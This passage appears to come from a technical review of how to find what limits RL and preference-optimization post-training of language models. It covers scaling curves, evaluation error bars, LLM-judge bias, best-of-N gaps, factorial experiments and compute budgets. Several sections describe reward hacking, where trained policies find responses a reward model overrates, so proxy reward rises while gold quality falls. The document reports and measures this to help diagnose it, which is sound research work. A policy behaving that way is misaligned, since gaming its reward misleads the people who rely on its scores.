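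The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8B policy on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The standard recipe in the table below used 768 responses per batch, 16 per prompt, and limited each response to about 14,000 tokens.

| Recipe | $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ | $B$ | Final level $A$ |
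|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 512 responses per batch | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 responses per batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| 8 responses per prompt | 2,542 | 2.44 | 0.585 |
| 32 responses per prompt | 2,936 | 2.07 | 0.595 |
| About 32,000 tokens per response | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Khatri and colleagues estimate a margin of error of 0.02 on the final level, based on three repeats of the standard recipe. The larger model's advantage far exceeds that margin. The gain of 0.035 from larger batches or longer responses is less certain, because two runs with errors of 0.02 in opposite directions would differ by 0.04 even if the changes had no effect. But both changes also improved results on separate tests, which makes a real effect more likely.

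A short comparison can favor a batch size that would fall behind in a longer run. If the policy solves 40% of the problems at the start, the fitted curves give 59.8% for the standard batch and 52.3% for the larger one after 10,909 GPU-hours. The larger batch would take the lead only at about 30,000 GPU-hours. This is consistent with the finding that 30% of a DPO run is often enough to rank settings, because that finding was about the ranking at the end of the same run rather than a much longer one.

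Short runs also make the final level hard to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) builds on the same curve, but most of its runs covered only the early part, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of reward. On that stretch, a team can compare how fast two runs improve but not where they will level off.

A training choice can raise the final level, $A$, in one recipe and not in another. Calculating the policy's output scores at higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early recipe. Removing the higher precision from the finished recipe left $A$ almost unchanged, probably because other improvements had already dealt with the same instability. Undoing any single choice in the finished recipe mostly slowed training and kept the final level within the margin of error.

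### Scaling laws for settings

If the best settings followed a formula, teams could tune small runs and extrapolate to large ones. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found such formulas for agents playing two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, but they didn't train any language models.

The best batch size grew with compute to the power of 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax, so with ten times as much compute, the best batch was about 2.5 times as large in Starpilot and 1.8 times as large in Craftax. The best learning rate hardly changed. (Its exponent for Craftax is small and positive in the text but small and negative in the table.) Settings extrapolated from runs with at most a tenth of the compute scored within about 2% of the best settings found by direct search.

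The exponents are unlikely to apply to preference optimization, because these agents learned from scratch, with small networks and rewards supplied by the game, while a language model starts with most of its abilities. Zheng and colleagues' procedure may be more useful. They trained several agents with each combination of settings and fitted their formulas to all the settings that could plausibly be the best, not just the one that scored highest. For DPO, Mahadik and colleagues found that the preferred learning rate mostly fell as models grew, but they had only one run per combination and advise against using the trend to predict settings for other sizes.

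### From checkable tasks to preferences

The DPO grids used preference pairs, but most of the evidence on batch size and training length comes from mathematics problems with checkable answers. The square-root rule for the learning rate should carry over fairly well to preference optimization, because it concerns random noise in the updates, which averaging over more responses reduces whatever the source of the rewards. Numerical precision should matter for the same reason. But a larger batch can't remove a reward model's consistent biases, because they push every update in the same direction.

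Advice on training length transfers less well. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes checkable rewards as a way to prevent policies from exploiting a learned reward model. If the checker is reliable and training is stable, extra compute is at worst wasted. But when a policy is trained against a reward model, the gold reward can peak and then fall. The curve of Khatri and colleagues can't represent that fall because it only rises. It might fit the proxy reward well and predict a high final level for a policy that is already getting worse. A setting that speeds up training can also make the decline start earlier, so teams should compare settings by their best independent score at any checkpoint rather than their final score.

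Math results help least with choosing the KL coefficient. Khatri and colleagues used no KL penalty, which is reasonable when the checker stays correct however far the policy moves. Ivison and colleagues found that with a learned reward model, the best coefficient depends on how good that model is, so a team should retune the coefficient whenever it changes its reward model.

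## How can the binding constraint be found in practice?

A team whose model has stopped improving can look for the cause by starting with the checks that take the fewest resources. It first checks the evaluation, because a misleading score would make every later comparison unreliable, and then retunes the training settings. Next, it compares the trained policy with best-of-N, which requires sampling but no training. If the cause is still unclear, it trains with different combinations of components. Finally, it divides each gain by the resources used to achieve it.

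### Is the plateau real?

Suppose a new reward model raises a policy's score from 70.0% to 71.6% on a test of 500 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ independent questions as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, which is about 2 points here. Treating the two scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of 2.9 points, so the 1.6-point gain could easily be luck. A real gain of that size could also easily go unnoticed.

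The team can do better by comparing the two policies question by question, since both tend to fail on the same hard questions. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

When two models' scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the scores has about the same error as a single score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this rule of thumb holds on many tests. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the error further, and neither pairing nor averaging requires new training. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant if the scores are independent, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

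Detecting a small gain still takes a large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain near a score of 50%, a team needs about 9,800 questions without pairing, or about 4,900 with pairing, by Wang's rule of thumb. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for such calculations. If several questions share a passage of text, their errors are correlated, and the test is less precise than one with the same number of independent questions. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP.

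These formulas leave out variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 76.4 and 68.7. The 7.7-point spread was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or recipe. They ran this check only after building five more datasets to fix what looked like a data problem.

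Reinforcement learning results may vary less across seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated runs on coding problems with three seeds and found standard deviations of up to about 0.5 points for a 32B policy and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7B policy. In *SD-Search* (2026), the standard deviation across five seeds was 1 point or less on tests with over 3,000 questions, but up to 2.8 points on a test with 125 questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, varied by up to 15 points when the same model answered again with a different seed.

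The choice of checkpoint also adds noise. In one comparison by Raychev and colleagues, two policies swapped rank between training steps 450 and 460, as one's gold rating rose from 414 to 542 Elo and the other's fell from 577 to 502. Averaging over several neighboring checkpoints takes little extra work and avoids basing a diagnosis on only one.

The team should also check for a ceiling by reading the answers that are still marked wrong. If most were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, the test can measure little further improvement. For win rates, the team can choose a stronger opponent, because detecting a given improvement in log-odds takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at a win rate of 90% as at 50%.

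### When the judge is a language model

More questions can't remove a judge's bias. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, considers a judge that marks each answer as good or bad. If it accepts a share $q_1$ of the good answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of the bad ones, a policy whose true success rate is $\theta$ will on average score

$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

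Suppose $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.7. When the true success rate rises from 50% to 60%, the score rises only from 60% to 66%. The judge's errors multiply every gain by $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, here 0.6, so a real improvement may look like a plateau.

A judge's error rates can also differ between two policies, which is a particular danger in preference optimization. Suppose training makes the policy's tone more confident, and the judge now rejects only half of its bad answers. The score rises from 60% to 70% even though the true success rate stays at 50%.

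Fiedler measured such differences on biology questions with known answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, $J$ was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them can make the comparison less accurate. On the biology questions, this correction ranked the better model below the other, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct value.

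A team can correct for the judge's bias by having people grade a random sample of each policy's answers. In the simplest version, the team takes the average human grade minus the average judge grade on that sample and adds it to the policy's overall judge score. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), when the judge's bias was substantial, uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true win rate, while intervals from several methods that used human labels contained it about 90% of the time.

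If the better evaluation shows steady progress, the search can stop. If the plateau remains, these checks don't identify its cause.

### Retune before blaming a component

Mahadik and colleagues' DPO experiments showed why each new component needs its own settings and why a search that pauses each run about 30% of the way through is often enough. The search should start around the old settings. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the team should widen the range before drawing conclusions. The compute budget has to include evaluation, which took 3,395 of the 11,849 GPU-hours that Mahadik and colleagues used.

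A large gain from retuning shows that the settings were at least part of the constraint. A search that finds no gain is weaker evidence that the settings are not the constraint, because it covers only the values tried and runs of about the same length as those in the search.

### Four scores and three gaps

The next test uses the gold standard, or the closest available substitute, to score four sets of responses to the same prompts. The first two sets are the starting policy's ordinary responses and the trained policy's responses. For the other two, the team samples N responses per prompt from the starting policy, then uses the gold standard to choose one and the reward model to choose another, which may be the same response.

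| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50 | 50 |
| Best-of-N, chosen by the gold standard | 70 | 53 |
| Best-of-N, chosen by the reward model | 58 | 52 |
| Trained policy | 57 | 52 |
| Headroom (gold choice minus starting policy) | 20 | 3 |
| Selection gap (gold choice minus reward model's choice) | 12 | 1 |
| Training gap (reward model's choice minus trained policy) | 1 | 0 |

In case A, the starting policy already writes some responses that are much better than its average, but selecting with the reward model gains only 8 of the 20 available points. The trained policy gains nearly as much as best-of-N with the same reward model, so the reward model is the likely constraint.

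In case B, even perfect selection gains only 3 points, and the reward model already achieves 2 of them, so the starting policy is the likely constraint. Before paying for demonstrations or a stronger model, the team should try a larger N. If the gold-chosen score keeps climbing, the policy can produce good responses but rarely does. If the score stays flat, the policy may not produce them, or the gold standard may fail to identify them.

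Headroom is easy to overestimate when the gold standard is a noisy judge, because the highest-scoring response is often one that the judge overrated. If 16 responses are equally good and the grading errors are independent and normally distributed, the best grade will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The team can remove most of this effect by choosing the best response with one set of grades and reporting its grade from a second, independent set, although any bias that affects both sets will remain.

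Some tests don't suit this comparison. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a policy that guesses at random will get at least one of 16 attempts right 99% of the time. A policy that is nearly always right is also a problem, because it leaves few wrong answers to reject. *RewardBench 2* sampled from a fairly weak policy because the stronger ones it tried gave too many correct answers.

Repeating the comparison on training prompts can also help diagnose problems with the prompts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) separates a policy's shortfall into parts that include poor optimization and poor generalization to new prompts. A training gap that appears on new prompts but not on training prompts suggests poor generalization, which more varied prompts may fix.

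### What causes a large training gap?

A large training gap doesn't necessarily mean the settings are wrong. In a counterexample from the *RewardBench 2* experiments, the PPO runs started from a policy that averaged 54.1 on the tests used for PPO.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model as the policy, moderate learning rate | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
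| Same base model as the policy, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Different base model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different tests, so only comparisons within a column are valid. The reward model with a different base did best on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but raised the PPO average by only 0.4 points. The reward model with the worst best-of-16 result raised it by 6.1 points. The team repeated the PPO runs at a lower KL coefficient for reward models with a different base, and the problem remained.

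A likely reason is that training exposes reward-model errors that rarely appear in best-of-16 samples. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) examines this in a model small enough to calculate exactly. When the reward model overrates poor outputs that are rare at first, flexible optimization of the policy raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, but further optimization lowers it to 0.40. A small sample from the starting policy would contain few of those outputs, so the reward model would look safe.

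The reward model's own scores help separate the possible causes. If the trained policy earns less reward than best-of-N, the optimizer is falling short, and the team should check the settings and the reward variance. If it earns as much or more but has a lower gold score, it has probably found responses that the reward model overrates. Raychev and colleagues recorded a case of this kind. Between steps 320 and 460, one policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. (The two scales aren't comparable, but the directions are.)

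The policy may also lose good responses during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies this as "coverage collapse". The team can test for it by sampling many responses from a middle checkpoint and measuring the headroom again.

### Why best-of-N is not an upper limit

A trained policy can beat the gold-chosen best-of-N, because training can raise the probability of responses that would almost never appear among N samples. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared policies trained to write code for drawings with the best of many attempts by an early checkpoint. By extrapolation, the early checkpoint would have needed between 1 million and 100 million samples to match the trained policies. A training gap of zero or less therefore doesn't prove that training is working as well as it could.

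The choice of N matters too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Best-of-16 can move at most 1.8 nats from the initial policy. If the trained policy has moved 5 nats, comparing it with best-of-16 mixes the quality of the training with the amount of optimization, so an N of about 400 is fairer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tests N from 1 to 405 and scores the chosen responses with a separate gold reward model. Of the three reward models tested, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its own choices the highest scores, but the gold model gave those choices the lowest.

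Matching a KL divergence of 20 nats would require an N of over a billion, so the team can instead use an earlier checkpoint with a smaller divergence. The formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence of best-of-N. If a policy has just two equally likely responses to a prompt, best-of-N can't move it by more than 0.69 nats, however large N is. Matching by the formula therefore works best for prompts with many possible responses.

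In theory, ideal training does about as well as best-of-N at equal KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N and the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective become equivalent in the limit. In practice, some of PPO's KL divergence comes from changes that don't affect quality, so a modest training gap is normal. A policy that performs worse than best-of-N at every checkpoint, including those with much higher KL divergence, is a more useful warning sign.

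It also matters whether the team compares win rates or average rewards. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-N is a nearly optimal way to use samples for win rate, but not for average reward. Best-of-N is therefore a more demanding benchmark when the team measures win rates.

### Swapping components

The gaps suggest which component to improve, but only training with a better one shows whether the final model benefits. A team can often test this before building the component. For example, it can use a strong but expensive judge as the reward in a short run, as long as a different judge evaluates the result. If the policy improves much more than it did with the current reward model, that reward model was holding it back.

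To find out whether two improvements depend on each other, the team trains all four combinations and calculates the cross difference, $\Delta$. Each score enters it once, so if the scores have independent errors with the same standard error $\sigma$, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = 4\sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = 2\sigma$$

The cross difference is thus twice as uncertain as a single score, while an ordinary gain, the difference between two scores, has an error of $1.4\sigma$. With $r$ runs per combination, the cross difference's error falls to $2\sigma/\sqrt{r}$. Measuring it as precisely as an ordinary gain takes four times as many runs in total.

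Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.7 points, at the low end of the seed variation in the 7B coding runs. With one run per combination, the 95% margin on the cross difference is ±2.7 points. With five runs per combination, or 20 in total, the margin is still ±1.2 points, which is too wide to confirm interactions of the size that appear in published tables.

The number of runs needed can be far higher. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take 11 runs of each version, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. A cross difference of 6.3 points would need 21 runs of each combination, or 84 in all. Two-by-two experiments are therefore best when the suspected interaction is large, such as a weak reward model making a new set of prompts useless.

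The team can avoid some of the error by having all four policies answer the same questions, calculating the cross difference for each question, and averaging the results, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Each combination also needs its own brief retuning with the same number of trials, because the best of ten noisy trials tends to look better than the best of three.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) is a good template for such an experiment, although it concerns pretraining. Sengupta tested five changes to a small language model with about 51 million active parameters, using a balanced set of 16 of the 32 possible combinations and training each with two seeds.

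One of the changes, an extra gate in the attention layers, lowered the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the basic model, but it made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations. A team that tested it only by itself would have expected a benefit that mostly disappears in combination with other changes. The largest interaction changed the benefit of one component by about 0.024, roughly half the average gain from the second-best change, and it appeared with both seeds.

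The repeats also changed the conclusions. The noise estimated from a single seed was nearly six times too high, so only three of the changes appeared to have a clear effect. With the second seed, the effects of a fourth change and several interactions were also clear.

Testing only half of the combinations makes some effects impossible to separate. With five changes, Sengupta could distinguish the interactions between pairs from each other, but not from some interactions among three changes. A team that tested four changes with only eight combinations couldn't tell, for example, whether an effect came from the interaction between the reward model and the policy or from the interaction between the prompts and the length of training.

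Testing many interactions also produces false alarms. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions from documents. One feature improved quality by 0.51 when a second feature was off and by 0.27 when it was on, which suggests that the two partly do the same job. But this interaction was the only one of 11 whose 95% interval excluded zero, and the interval's upper end was just −0.01. If no interactions existed and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one looked significant. A team should choose the interaction it wants to test before it sees the results, or repeat the runs that produced a surprise.

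### Which gain is worth its cost?

The binding constraint depends on cost as well as effect size, so it isn't necessarily the component with the largest effect. Suppose the team in case A has measured the effects of three possible improvements, each with a standard error of 0.5 points.

| Improvement | Gain | Cost | Gain per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | 3.0 | $60,000 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
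| 20,000 more preference pairs | 1.5 | $40,000 | 0.38 ± 0.13 |
| Wider search over settings | 0.8 | $8,000 | 1.00 ± 0.63 |

The search over settings looks best, but its advantage is uncertain because dividing its estimated gain by the few resources it needs magnifies any error in the estimate. It is still a sensible first choice, since the team loses little if it fails. Afterward the team has to measure again, because a second search will probably produce a smaller gain than the first.

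Returns on data can fall especially fast. In the upper bound by Aouad and colleagues, when data is the limit, going from 60,000 to 120,000 comparisons adds slightly less than going from 1,000 to 2,000, but requires 60 times as many new comparisons.

Compute used for one change can't be used for another, even if the team has already paid for it. In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, the sampling budget is the number of prompts per step times the responses per prompt times the number of updates. Doubling the responses per prompt on a fixed budget therefore means halving one of the other two, and the team should subtract what it loses by doing so from the gain it credits to the extra responses.

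### How to divide a compute budget

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, extend this accounting to the whole training run. They split its compute into three parts and define the update share $\rho$:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{sampling}} + C_{\text{updates}} + C_{\text{scoring}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{C_{\text{updates}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

They trained policies with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO, using two responses per prompt. They updated only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. Within each of three compute budgets, they varied the adapter size and the number of training steps. A larger policy uses more compute per token, so the 7B policy got only about a fifth as many steps as the 1.5B policy.

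For the 3B policy, they also compared five kinds of reward in 135 runs. Three used rules, such as whether the final answer was correct. The fourth used an inexpensive imitation of a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, and the fifth used a real one with 7B parameters. The runs that earned the most reward had update shares of about 0.72 with the rule-based rewards, 0.45 with the imitation and 0.44 with the real model.

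These look like recommendations for dividing a budget, but they are probably just a result of how the study counts compute. If $N$ is the size of the policy, $R$ the size of the reward model and $f$ the size of the adapters relative to the policy, the cost formulas give

$$\rho = \frac{6N(0.85 + 0.15f)}{6N(0.85 + 0.15f) + 2(N+R)}$$

The ranges for $\rho$ below assume the usual 2 operations per parameter and token for generating or scoring text and 6 for training, because Wilhelm and Kao don't list the values they used. They also assume that each sampled token enters one update. The number of steps cancels out, and the adapters are too small to matter much. With rule-based rewards, $\rho$ must lie between 0.718 and 0.722 for any adapters up to a tenth of the policy's size. With a 3B policy and a 7B reward model, it must lie between 0.433 and 0.438. The reported best values, 0.719–0.720 and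 0.440–0.444, are almost the same, so the experiments seem to have compared very few ways of dividing the budget. Wilhelm and Kao warn that the lower share doesn't mean process reward models need less learning.

The results on separate tests are also inconclusive. Wilhelm and Kao used 250 questions from each of two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH-500. The best accuracy for each kind of reward ranged from 0.698 to 0.714, a difference of 0.016, or eight questions out of 500. By Miller's formula, a single score near 0.7 on 500 questions has a standard error of 0.020, which is larger than that difference. Each figure is also the best of several training setups, which adds noise to the comparison. For all three kinds of reward that it graded, a separate judge of reasoning quality ranked the same setup first, and it was not the setup with the highest accuracy. That agreement is suggestive, but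 if the judge had ranked the three setups at random, the same one would have come first every time in one case out of nine.

Wilhelm and Kao also propose a procedure called RACE (Reward-Aware Compute Allocation) for finding a good division from a small grid of pilot experiments. A team using RACE fits a curve of reward against $\log\rho$ to the pilot results. If the curve has a stable peak inside the tested range, the team runs new experiments near it. If the peak is at the edge of the range, the team tries values beyond that edge. If the fit is unstable, the team stays near the best pilot run.

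In tests on the pilot data, RACE always correctly identified whether a high or low update share was better. But the new runs it led to earned no more reward than the best pilot run. When Wilhelm and Kao compared several curves, a flat line, which ignores $\rho$, best predicted the left-out runs. They blame noise and the mixing of different model and adapter sizes. One would also expect a flat line if $\rho$ barely changed. They present RACE as a diagnostic and don't promise better results.

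The three-way accounting is still useful for estimating how much compute a reward model uses. By the formula above, a 7B reward model takes about 40% of the compute when it scores a 3B policy. On a fixed compute budget, a team that switches to it from a rule-based reward gets only about 60% as many training steps. The switch helps only if the better reward improves the policy by more than the lost steps would have.

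### From symptom to test

The table lists common symptoms with the constraint to suspect first and a test that could confirm it. "Experiments" in the last column means published runs show the connection directly, although often in only one or two pipelines. "Reasoning" means it follows from how the pipeline works, but no experiment has tested it as a diagnosis.

| Symptom | Likely constraint | Confirming test | Basis |
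|---|---|---|---|
| Gains are no larger than the difference between repeated runs | Evaluation | Add seeds and questions, and compare question by question | Experiments |
| The judge reports gains that people don't see | Evaluation | Have people grade a sample of each policy's answers | Experiments |
| A new component or dataset does worse at the old settings | Settings | Retune briefly for each version | Experiments |
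| Reward is flat and KL divergence has barely changed | Settings, or too little reward variance | Raise the learning rate or lower β, then check the spread of scores | Reasoning |
| Reward rises while the gold score falls | Reward model | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, then train with a stronger judge | Experiments |
| Gold-chosen best-of-N barely beats the starting policy | Starting policy | Increase N, then add a few demonstrations | Reasoning |
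| Gold-chosen best-of-N is good, but the reward model's choices are poor | Reward model | Use a stronger judge as the reward in a short run | Reasoning |
| The reward model's choices are good, but the trained policy is poor | Settings, or reward errors that only training finds | Compare the reward of the trained policy with that of best-of-N | Experiments for reward errors, reasoning for the test |
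| Most groups of responses are all right or all wrong | Prompts, or the starting policy if all are wrong | Change the difficulty, or add demonstrations | Experiments |
| Reward rises on training prompts but not on new ones | Too few or too similar prompts | Train on a quarter of the prompts for the same number of steps | Reasoning |
| Two improvements each fail alone | Both components | Train all four combinations, with repeats | Reasoning |
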